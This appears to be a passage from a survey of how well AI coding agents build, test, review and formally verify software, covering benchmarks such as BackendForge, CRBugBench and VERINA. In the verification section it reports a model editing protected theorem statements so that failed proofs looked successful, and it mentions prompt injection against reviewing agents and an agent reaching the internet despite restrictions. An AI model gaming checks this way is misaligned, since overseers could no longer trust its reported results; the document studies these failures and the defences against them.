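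The kernel figures also overstate cheating, because a genuine speedup in one part may do little for the whole. If a kernel takes 5 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed cuts training time by only 2.5 per cent, which a noisy measurement could easily miss.

### Agents that write integration tests

An agent could find these faults by writing good integration tests, but the Java study by Xu and colleagues shows why this is difficult. A test of the XML component with its real dependencies has to create several objects correctly and call them in the right order. A model given only the component's source code tried to create the component in a way that did not exist, then started an element without naming it. Some of these errors occur because the model lacks information about the project, but others persist because it does not follow the information it has.

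IntTestGen addresses both problems. It searches the project for places where existing code creates and uses the same objects, and gives these examples to the model. It then runs the test the model writes and requests a repair if the test fails. It checks the repaired test against a list of the classes and functions that exist and a record of which calls may follow which. It also keeps notes on repairs that worked.

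Xu and colleagues compared IntTestGen with PANTA, an existing tool that also uses a language model, and ran both on the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The older projects date from before 2019, so the model's training data may include them. The newer ones appeared after the training cutoff.

| Measure | Older projects: IntTestGen | Older projects: PANTA | Newer projects: IntTestGen | Newer projects: PANTA |
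|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of the tested class covered (%) | 88.8 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 53.3 |
| Planted errors caught (%) | 52.0 | 38.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Lines covered in other classes, per project | 1,197 | 819 | 279 | 224 |

On the newer projects, IntTestGen produced fewer tests, 114 per project against 191, and they ran far more code but caught nearly the same share of planted errors. As with tests of single functions, tests can run more code without checking that it works correctly. Xu and colleagues note that it is still hard to write precise expected results for complicated behaviour.

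The call-order record mattered most for components like the XML writer. Removing it cut the share of planted errors caught in the XML writer's project from 47.1 to 21.8 per cent. PANTA's tests used mocks for only 7 of the 130 classes, so mocks explain only part of its weaker results on the older projects. However, seven of the nine tests for the class that writes XML used them.

None of these figures directly measures how many integration faults the tests find. The planted errors were all inside the class under test, not in the connections between classes. IntTestGen also keeps only tests that pass on the current program. If a test fails because two classes already conflict, IntTestGen will treat the test as broken and try to repair it. The resulting tests can catch later changes that break working connections, but they are poorly suited to checking a system that an agent has just built.

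### Whole services and programs that keep growing

In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models build 56 complete backend services, which store an application's data and answer requests. For each service, the model received a written specification and a formal description of every request the service had to handle. The evaluators then ran the finished service and sent it requests from hidden tests. A service succeeded only if it passed every test.

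With an initial set of 7,250 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 58.9 per cent of the services and GPT-5.5 on 55.4 per cent. When Guo and colleagues added 640 tests, about 11 per service, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 17.9 per cent and GPT-5.5's to 28.6 per cent. Many of the new tests checked who may see or change which data, and whether one request correctly affects later ones. Tests of stored data made up 19.7 per cent of the new tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of the initial set.

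All-or-nothing scoring makes such a fall steeper. The average service must pass 141 tests, so one with a 99.5 per cent chance of passing each test independently would pass them all only about half the time. The way the new tests were chosen also contributed. A model proposed them, and Guo and colleagues kept only those that a model-written reference service failed and that a reviewing model found support for in the specification. The new tests therefore target mistakes that models tend to make. They are fair, since the specification supports them, but 640 tests chosen at random would probably have caused a smaller fall.

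In a further experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro could run the hidden tests while it worked. The results showed only whether its service had passed and, if not, whether it had failed during building, starting or testing. The model succeeded on 7 of the 56 services, up from 2. For those five extra services, it could apparently build what was required once it had feedback that something was wrong. Most services still failed, and in one case the model submitted its work after a ninth failed check, although it could have continued.

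Software also has to keep working as people add to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each stage the agent starts with its own earlier code but no memory of the conversation that produced it, and it never sees the tests.

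GPT-5.5 did best, but its results depended heavily on what counted as success. It passed the tests of behaviour that the specification stated or showed at 66.8 per cent of the stages. It passed every test of the new stage, including unusual cases and errors, at 28.1 per cent. When Orlanski and colleagues also required it to pass all tests from earlier stages, the figure was 14.8 per cent. No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. One early mistake, if never repaired, causes every later stage to fail too, so the fall from 28.1 to 14.8 per cent does not show that the agent kept breaking old features.

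The code also deteriorated, with the average number of highly complex functions rising from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem. Untidy code may make later changes harder, but tidying it did not prevent the failures here. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code made its programs much tidier, but the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

### Connecting existing services

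Many integration jobs involve connecting software that already works. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark containing 100 such tasks. The agent might have to take new contacts from a customer database, send each one a welcome email and record the time in the database. Tests then query the services directly to check the result. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, at 50.7 per cent.

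Kottamasu and colleagues attributed 52 per cent of the failed runs to insufficient verification. In one task, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to email an alert about products that were low in stock. The email arrived and five of the seven tests passed, but the email listed three products when there were six, and the agent had never compared its list with the stock database. The 52 per cent is only a rough guide. It includes some runs that stalled without making progress, about 14 per cent of the total, which are not obviously failures of checking, and language models helped sort the runs, under human oversight.

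Later models do better on these tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 61.3 per cent in June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) by Mercor, the company behind the benchmark. Mercor observed that this model spent less effort searching than its predecessor and more on checking its edits as it made them. Mercor's later leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.1 per cent.

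A program may pass these tests without delivering the right data. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined the test code of the 25 public integration tasks. In 13 of them, a program could alter the data and still pass every test. One task is to write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Its six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a non-empty file appears in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. Three scripts that uploaded wrong data passed all six, and adding a single comparison caught all three. The audit does not show that any agent's faulty program passed, and the published scores come from a separate, private set of tasks.

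The SpecBench, BackendForge and SlopCodeBench papers tested no model later than GPT-5.5's generation, so their figures are probably too low for the newest models. The best recent evidence on whole programs comes from ProgramBench, which gives an agent a finished program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the program from scratch. End-to-end tests then compare the rebuilt program with the original. The 100 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists scores of 20.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 scores 98.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where each task covers a single issue.

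Models that can fix almost any single issue in that benchmark are therefore still far from reliably rebuilding a large program. An agent that has the original program can in principle run it and the rebuilt version on the same input and compare the outputs, so a lack of correct answers to check against is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The agent still has to think of the inputs that matter and fix the errors it finds.

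### Building a held-out suite

A team that lets an agent build a large system needs tests of its own that the agent cannot see. The place to start is a list of the things that vary in normal use. For the shop's refunds, these could be the payment method, the amount, the state of the order and the currency. With three options for each, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of options at least once:

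| Payment | Amount | Order | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 499 | Not shipped | Euro |
| Card | 500 | Shipped | Pound |
| Card | 501 | Partly refunded | Dollar |
| Transfer | 499 | Shipped | Dollar |
| Transfer | 500 | Partly refunded | Euro |
| Transfer | 501 | Not shipped | Pound |
| Voucher | 499 | Partly refunded | Pound |
| Voucher | 500 | Not shipped | Dollar |
| Voucher | 501 | Shipped | Euro |

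These nine tests cover only a third of the three-way combinations, so the team should add any others it knows are risky or common. It should also test sequences, such as refunding an order and then cancelling it, or sending the same refund request twice.

Writing down the expected results often reveals gaps in the specification. The owner's limit of 500 euros, for example, does not settle whether a refund of 501 dollars needs approval. A test that assumes either answer would impose a requirement the agent could not have known. Guo and colleagues met this problem with requests to delete something that does not exist, which one service may treat as an error and another as a success. They rejected any test that the specification did not clearly support. A team can do the same by attaching to each test the sentence in the specification that justifies it, and asking the owner to decide where there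 is none. It should not copy their rule of discarding tests that the reference program already passes, because those tests may catch a fault in the next version.

Invalid inputs need separate tests, as Claude's C Compiler showed. For each rule in the specification, the team can write a request that breaks it: a negative refund, a refund larger than the original payment, or a request from someone who is not on the staff. The test should check that the program rejects the request and that no money has moved and no record has changed. Each invalid request should be paired with a valid one that differs in a single detail, so that a program that rejects everything also fails.

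Every test should check the final result in the systems that record it. After a refund, for example, a test should read the amount from the payment service and the new balance from the order system, not just check that the page displayed "refund complete". The team can test these checks by deliberately corrupting the results, such as by swapping two customers or changing an amount, and confirming that the suite fails.

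The suite also needs enough tests to support a conclusion. A program that passes 11 tests drawn at random from real use could still fail almost a quarter of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it passes all 100 of 100 such tests, that limit falls to about 3 per cent. This calculation doesn't work for tests chosen to be difficult, so it helps to include some requests drawn at random from real use.

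The team should give the agent some combination tests, since these helped so much on the SQL database, and keep others of the same kind hidden on a machine the agent cannot reach. Once the team shows the agent a hidden test that failed, it should write a new hidden test to replace it. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the tests if the agent can request it repeatedly, so the team should keep one set for a single run just before release.

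## Reviewing proposed changes for bugs

Even a good held-out test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so most teams also have a person or an agent read each pull request before merging it. Reviewing a pull request differs from judging a single short program because much of the relevant code lies outside the change.

### How an agent reviews a change

A reviewer starts from a *diff*, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. An agent also receives the pull request's title and description and a copy of the whole project. It usually reads the diff, opens the changed files, searches for other code that depends on them, and lists its findings with the most serious first.

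Suppose a pull request changes the shop's refund function to return cents, but the code for the monthly accounts still treats the result as euros. The new lines may be correct on their own and that code isn't in the diff, so a reviewer will miss the bug unless it looks for every place that uses the function.

Many benchmarks score reviews by how well they match the comments that human reviewers left. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that tools including Claude Code and Codex identified only about 40 per cent of the issues people had raised. This low score is hard to interpret because human reviewers comment on matters of taste and overlook real bugs. An agent gets credit for repeating a reviewer's complaint about a variable's name but not for finding a bug the reviewers missed.

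People also write kinds of review comments that agents rarely attempt. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) classified 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects. Over 95 per cent of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect, while people also asked what the code was for, discussed tests and explained conventions. An agent could therefore find every bug in a change and still match few of the comments people make for these other purposes.

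### Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with CRBugBench, a benchmark released in October 2026 that counts only bugs developers confirmed and fixed. The researchers wanted to know whether agents could both write and review software in a "lights-off" factory, one that runs without people.

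Human reviewers caught half of the benchmark's bugs before the code was merged. To find these bugs, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from popular open-source projects, removed unsuitable ones such as comments by bots, and sampled up to 90 per project. A language model then discarded comments that weren't about bugs, such as those on style or naming, which left 865 comments.

The other half got past human reviewers, and the researchers traced these bugs back from their later fixes. They took the lines that each fix changed or deleted and ran *git blame*, a command that shows which earlier change last touched each line. They treated the pull request responsible for most of those lines as the likely source of the bug. This method can identify the wrong change. If one developer writes a faulty line and another later re-indents it, git blame will point to the re-indentation.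 The researchers therefore used a language model to check whether each pull request had introduced the bug, and it kept 736 of 1,168. Removing vague or mismatched bug reports left 689.

The researchers checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected. So even a perfect reviewer would probably score a little below 100 per cent.

The final benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 projects, 500 of each kind. Each agent received the project as it stood at the time, without any later history, and was not told that the change contained a bug. Three language models then voted on whether each finding described the known bug. The main score is recall within five comments, the share of tasks in which one of the agent's five highest-ranked findings matched the bug. The researchers used the same procedure to build another 800 tasks from two very large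 private codebases at one company.

### How many bugs the agents found

The table gives recall within five comments on the open-source tasks for five of the ten models. All of them ran in the same agent program, GitHub's Copilot CLI.

| Model | Bugs people caught (%) | Bugs people missed (%) | All bugs (%) | Findings per review | Cost per review ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 47.7 | 2.3 | 1.22 |
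| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 58.3 | 2.8 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 71.9 | 6.3 | 2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 3.1 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 3.1 | 0.62 |

Opus 5 came out in July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6. Part of the improvement comes from Opus 5 writing more. Opus 4.6 averaged about two findings per review, so it rarely used all five places. When only the top finding is counted, recall rose from 36 to 42 per cent, a much smaller gain. Opus 5 is therefore better mainly because it keeps searching after it has found something. The study tested no model released after July 2026, so its figures are probably too low for current ones.

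Human reviewers score 50 per cent because the researchers built the sample from 500 bugs that people caught and 500 that they missed, so Opus 5's score of 71.9 per cent does not show that it beats them. Yang and colleagues note that their search found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but that projects with more or less thorough reviews would have a different mix.

Suppose a team's reviewers catch a share $h$ of the bugs that anyone eventually finds, and Opus 5 keeps the two rates in the table. Opus 5 then catches

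$$0.796\,h+0.642\,(1-h),$$

which is more than $h$ only if $h$ is below about 76 per cent. A team with very thorough reviewers could therefore lose by replacing them, while a team with hurried ones could gain a lot.

When Yang and colleagues combine the findings of the agent and the human reviewers, recall is 82.1 per cent. This figure also depends on how the set of bugs was constructed, since it is the average of 100 per cent of the bugs people caught and 64.2 per cent of those they missed. It assumes that people would find just as many bugs with an agent's review in front of them as without one. Opus 5 alone missed about 100 of the 500 bugs that people caught.

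Recall was up to 25.5 per cent lower on the private codebases. Only 22.8 per cent of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap. Memorisation may explain some of the rest, because the open-source bugs and their fixes are public and may have been in the models' training data, while the private code was not. A company with private code can therefore expect results closer to the lower figures, though two codebases from one company are a narrow sample.

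### Where agents miss bugs

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each condition affects the odds of finding a bug when the others stay the same. The odds were 2.6 times as high for a bug visible in the diff as for one that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running the program. An agent that finds 70 per cent of visible bugs would therefore find about 47 per cent of otherwise similar bugs that aren't visible in the diff.

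Larger changes were also harder to review. For a change one standard deviation larger than average, measured on a logarithmic scale, the same 70 per cent chance of success would fall to about 58 per cent. Changes that mixed source code with tests or configuration were harder too. Pull requests that fix a bug had about half the odds of a successful review of those that add a feature, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else the fix breaks. The programming language and the size of the project had no clear effect.

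Agents usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Across the six largest models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2 per cent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. Sometimes they trusted the change's author too much. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what a code comment and the pull request's description both said it was meant to do, and every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

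Running the code can expose such mistakes, but the agents mostly read and searched. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 per cent of its turns, or steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 per cent. Opus 5 also took a median of 35 turns, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that the other models missed. When reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that the code could identify the video on only two of nine livestream pages. That it could fetch these pages suggests that the benchmark's restrictions on internet access were incomplete, although an AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.

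### What people and agents each find

Agents did relatively better than people on severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable, but relatively worse on maintainability problems, such as code that will be hard to change later.

However, the way the sample was built exaggerates this contrast. A bug counts as missed by human reviewers only if someone later reported and fixed it. Users report crashes but rarely report code that is hard to maintain. Most maintainability problems that reviewers missed therefore never entered the sample, which makes reviewers look better at finding them than they are.

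These results are also weak evidence about false alarms, because every change in CRBugBench contained a known bug. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and those that did not match the known bug could have been other real bugs, trivial points or mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) scored both the bugs found and the usefulness of the comments across 174 changes, each with one known bug. A comment counted as useful if it identified the known bug or made another valid point.

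GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each found about a third of the known bugs after revising their own reviews, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs, although 78.0 per cent of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would probably overrate it. The usefulness scores are generous because the judging models were instructed to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The two GPT models could not open other files or run code, so the share of bugs they found is not comparable with the CRBugBench figures.

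How often developers adopt a reviewer's suggestions is another rough indication of their quality. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from agents and 56.5 per cent of those from people. A suggestion that developers don't adopt isn't necessarily wrong, since a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague.

The changes in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. If stronger writers' errors are harder to catch, as the earlier evidence suggests, recall could be lower on agent-written changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 8.8 per cent of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, usually by the same product that had written the code. CRBugBench does not show how well such reviews work.

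### The case for ending human review

Some organisations have already set opposing rules on whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request.

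*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for the vast majority of changes. It says agents can do everything teams use code review for, which is to find defects, enforce conventions, share knowledge and keep track of how the software is changing, and do it more cheaply. It also argues that human review of agents' code gives only an illusion of safety, because a busy reviewer will approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests. The paper adds that human review becomes a bottleneck as agents write more code, and that as agents catch more bugs, fewer remain for human reviewers to find, though their time costs as much as before. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

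The essay presents no new experiment. Its main evidence is that agents resolve most of the issues in SWE-bench, which shows that they can write code but not that they can check it. Its evidence on reviewing comes mostly from much older systems.

CRBugBench is a better test and supports part of the argument. Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that had got past human reviewers. Opus 4.6 missed 40.9 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and five months later Opus 5 missed 20.4 per cent, which is the trend Monperrus predicts. A review by Opus 5 costs about three dollars and takes ten minutes, while a human reviewer may not reply until the next day.

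But by the same figures, replacing human reviewers with Opus 5 would have let through a fifth of the bugs the reviewers caught. Recall was lower on private code, so the loss could be larger there. Monperrus also counts bug fixes among the routine changes that an agent could approve alone, but agents had about half the usual odds of finding a bug in those changes.

To deal with missed bugs, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change is merged. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and in the Selenium case every model made the same one. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in a change that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. The Selenium case suggests that a comment can also mislead an agent when its writer simply made a mistake.

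The claim that human reviewers add little is harder to test. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT using GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

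The developers who worked alone found a median of 50 per cent of the planted problems. This is a real measurement of human performance, unlike the 50 per cent in CRBugBench. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also reported a median of 50 per cent, although that review had identified 42 per cent on average. They concentrated on the lines it pointed to, and reported more minor problems but no greater number of serious ones. Their reviews took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for developers working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment.

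This supports Monperrus's suspicion that a person who reviews after an agent may add very little. It also means a team cannot count on the combined 82.1 per cent if its reviewers read the agent's findings first. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own. This keeps their search independent but saves them no time.

The experiment was small, with 24 reviews per condition and no program longer than 528 lines, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. A stronger agent would give reviewers more real bugs to start from, and the developers in the experiment usually kept the real bugs they were given. When they had the complete review, they typically reported all the planted problems.

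Evidence from working projects is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests and found that agents' involvement was often associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews. However, the study measured quality by warning signs such as very large changes, and did not count bugs. In a survey by Newman and colleagues at one large software company, 78 per cent of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said AI had lowered it. The developers in Tufano's experiment felt no more confident with an AI review than without one, so opinions may depend on the tool and how people use it.

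Open-source developers have come to review a larger share of agents' work themselves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14 per cent, which is typical of human-written pull requests.

Yang and colleagues would let agents approve changes alone only when the changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm. Monperrus would also have people review some changes, but disagrees about which ones need it. For now, Yang and colleagues' rule fits the evidence better, because the bugs agents missed were concentrated in large, mixed and bug-fixing changes, many of which a team would consider routine. If the share of human-caught bugs that agents miss keeps halving, their rule will soon no longer be the better fit.

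### Raising recall and what it costs

The table shows what happened when Yang and colleagues changed how GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its reviews. Recall is again within five comments.

| Method | Bugs people caught (%) | Bugs people missed (%) | Findings per review | Cost per review ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.6 | 49.0 | 3.1 | 1.77 |
| Prompt asking for a comprehensive review | 71.3 | 54.0 | 4.6 | 1.59 |
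| Second agent improves the review | 67.1 | 52.0 | 3.6 | 3.62 |
| Three reviews merged | 68.0 | 53.6 | 3.9 | 6.31 |
| Five reviews merged | 70.4 | 53.6 | 4.1 | 9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models merged | 66.8 | 52.8 | 3.4 | 6.24 |
| One agent directs several others | 61.9 | 55.0 | 3.6 | 6.44 |

A prompt requesting every finding, ranked by severity, did at least as well as merging five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. The default prompt requests only important findings, so the model may discard a real bug it is unsure about. Requesting everything works because models rank their findings well, with 89 per cent of the matches among the top three. Using different models helped no more than using the same one three times.

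The benefit depends on the model. The comprehensive prompt raised Opus 4.8's recall by 5.8 points and cost 10 per cent more, but it did not improve Opus 5's recall within five comments, presumably because Opus 5 already writes long reviews. Pereira and colleagues found a similar pattern when models criticised and revised their own reviews. GPT-5-mini's recall of known bugs rose by 7 to 13 points, depending on the judge, while the stronger GPT-5.2's rose by only 3 to 6 points, which could have been chance.

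Raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, improves results a lot at the low end. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 36 per cent at the lowest setting and 57 per cent at the highest, which cost 23 times as much. The setting used for the main results already scored 55.9 per cent, so the highest one added very little.

Changing the model can be a better use of money than adding reviewers. One default review by Opus 5 found more bugs than five merged reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, for less than a third of the price. Luna found 78 per cent as many bugs as Opus 5 for 21 per cent of the cost, so it may be good enough for small changes. The agent program also matters: Opus 5 did better in GitHub's Copilot CLI, where it started no sub-agents, than in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it started an average of nine per review and cost much more. Most of the researchers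 work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so an independent comparison would be useful.

These prices leave out the time people spend reading the findings. For a team with 200 pull requests a month, Opus 5 would write about 1,250 findings with the default prompt and 2,000 with the comprehensive prompt. At two minutes each, reading them would take 42 or 67 hours a month, respectively. A limit of five findings per review would keep this below 34 hours. With the default prompt, that limit lowers recall by about five points compared with a limit of ten.

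Some ways to improve agents' reviews require little extra reading. Splitting a large or mixed pull request into smaller ones removes two of the conditions under which agents miss bugs. To help an agent find bugs outside the diff, a team can give it written notes on how the parts of the system depend on one another. The team can also tell the agent to ignore the author's claims about what the code does until the agent has run the code, though Yang and colleagues did not test that instruction separately.

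## Proving code correct with a machine checker

Formal verification can show that software is correct on inputs nobody tried, which tests and reviews cannot do. Someone writes the specification in logic, a person or a model supplies a proof that the program meets it on every permitted input, and a separate program checks the proof.

### One function and its proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate the method with a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to $n$. A similar function looks like this:

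```
method AddUpTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant 2 * total == k * (k + 1)
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The language is Dafny, which has a built-in verifier that searches for the proof automatically. The `requires` line is the *precondition*, which limits the inputs the function has to handle. The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, which the result must satisfy. Together they form the specification. The `invariant` lines help the verifier by stating *loop invariants*, which are facts that hold before the loop starts and stay true on every pass.

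The verifier cannot run the loop for every $n$, so it reasons about one pass at a time. Before the first pass, $k$ and the total are both 0, and both invariants hold. If they hold at the start of a pass, twice the total is $k(k+1)$. The pass adds $k+1$ to the total, so twice the total becomes

$$k(k+1)+2(k+1)=(k+1)(k+2),$$

which is the same invariant for the new value of $k$. The loop stops when $k$ is no longer below $n$. The first invariant keeps $k$ from exceeding $n$, so at that point $k=n$ and twice the total is $n(n+1)$, as the postcondition requires. Dafny also checks that the loop eventually stops. The argument covers every $n$ from 0 upwards.

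Suppose the author had swapped the two lines inside the loop. The function would still return the right answer for $n=0$, so a test at 0 would pass. But the verifier would reject the function, because each pass would add $k$ instead of $k+1$. A pass that started with the invariant true would end with the total one too small.

A rejection does not prove that the program is wrong. Without the second invariant, Dafny would reject the correct program too, because it would have no information about the total when the loop ended.

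### A checker outside the model

Lean, the other language in much of this research, is a programming language and proof assistant. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a Lean proof. A model that writes proofs therefore doesn't have to judge them reliably, because the kernel will reject a bad one however convincing it looks.

The checker must also be sound. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Dafny relies on a large automated solver, a kind of software with a history of bugs, while Lean's kernel deserves more trust because it is small.

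Agents can also get around a checker. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that the open model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it had been told not to change, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits made failed attempts look like successes.

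Simple mechanical rules prevent most of this. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, accept a proof only if its theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the original and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

In November 2026, several independent checkers accepted a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Claude, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result showed what a model can prove when people have fixed the statement and outside programs check the proof.

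Software rarely comes with a formal specification. Once the checker is secure, the main risk is that the specification does not express what the user wanted.

### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

The rule that refunds above 500 euros need approval might become this postcondition, where `b` is true if the refund has to wait for a manager:

```
ensures amount > 500 ==> b
```

The arrow means "implies". A program that sends every refund to a manager, even a one-euro refund, satisfies this specification, and Dafny would verify it. The arrow has to run both ways, as in `amount > 500 <==> b`. If a model misread "above 500" and wrote `>=` in the specification, the verifier would certify the faulty program and reject the correct one.

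*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that looks up a key in a sorted list and returns its position, or −1 if the key is missing. A weak postcondition might require only that the result lie between −1 and the length of the list. A program that always returns −1 satisfies this condition without searching the list.

Weak specifications are tempting because they are easier to prove. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate ten Python functions into a verification language. The model could not handle very complex postconditions and fell back on the simplest specification available.

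*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) defines the two ways a specification can go wrong. Let $\phi$ be the set of programs that meet the intended specification and $\hat\phi$ the set that meet the specification the model wrote. The model's specification is *sound* if $\hat\phi\subseteq\phi$, meaning it admits no incorrect programs, and *complete* if $\phi\subseteq\hat\phi$, meaning it excludes no correct ones. An unsound specification therefore leads to false acceptances, and an incomplete one leads to false rejections.

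Their example is a function that removes the element at position $k$ from a list, counting from 0. The correct precondition is that $k$ is less than the length of the list. If the model writes "less than the length minus one", the specification is unsound, because a program could then do anything when $k$ is the last position. If it writes "less than the length plus one", the specification is incomplete, because a correct program would also have to handle a position that does not exist.

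### Code, specification and proof compared

VERINA has 189 small programming tasks in Lean and scores a model separately on writing the program, writing the specification, and proving that a given program meets a given specification. VeriContest, a later benchmark described by Serbanuta and colleagues, does the same for competition problems in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The table gives the share of tasks that the best model in each original evaluation got right on one attempt.

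| Benchmark | Model | Code (%) | Specification (%) | Proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 72.6 | 52.3 | 4.9 |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 92.2 | 48.3 | 14.0 |

On both benchmarks, models were far better at writing programs than at proving them correct. But a single attempt is a harsh test for proofs, because people and agents normally write them by trying a step, reading the checker's error message and trying again. With up to 64 rounds of this feedback, the best proof score in VERINA's original evaluation reached 20.1 per cent.

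Proof scores have since risen sharply. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's prover, Aristotle, settled 183 of the 189 VERINA tasks, proving 160 programs correct and showing that the other 23 did not meet their specifications. One of those 23 was supposed to return the $k$ most frequent numbers in a list, but it violated its postcondition on the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with $k=2$. Harmonic blames the postcondition, which mishandled ties. Attempting a proof can therefore reveal errors in the specification as well as in the program.

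In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues translated all 1,007 VeriContest programs and their specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Lean accepted 71 per cent of the proofs at the first official check, though the agent could test drafts privately before submitting them.

This setting was easier than GPT-5.5's single attempt, and the researchers work for the company that makes the translation tool. However, Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so their validity doesn't depend on trusting the researchers. Under the benchmark's original Rust protocol, Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so the change of language doesn't explain the result either. Smaller models have improved just as quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sampled theorems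 it attempted, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

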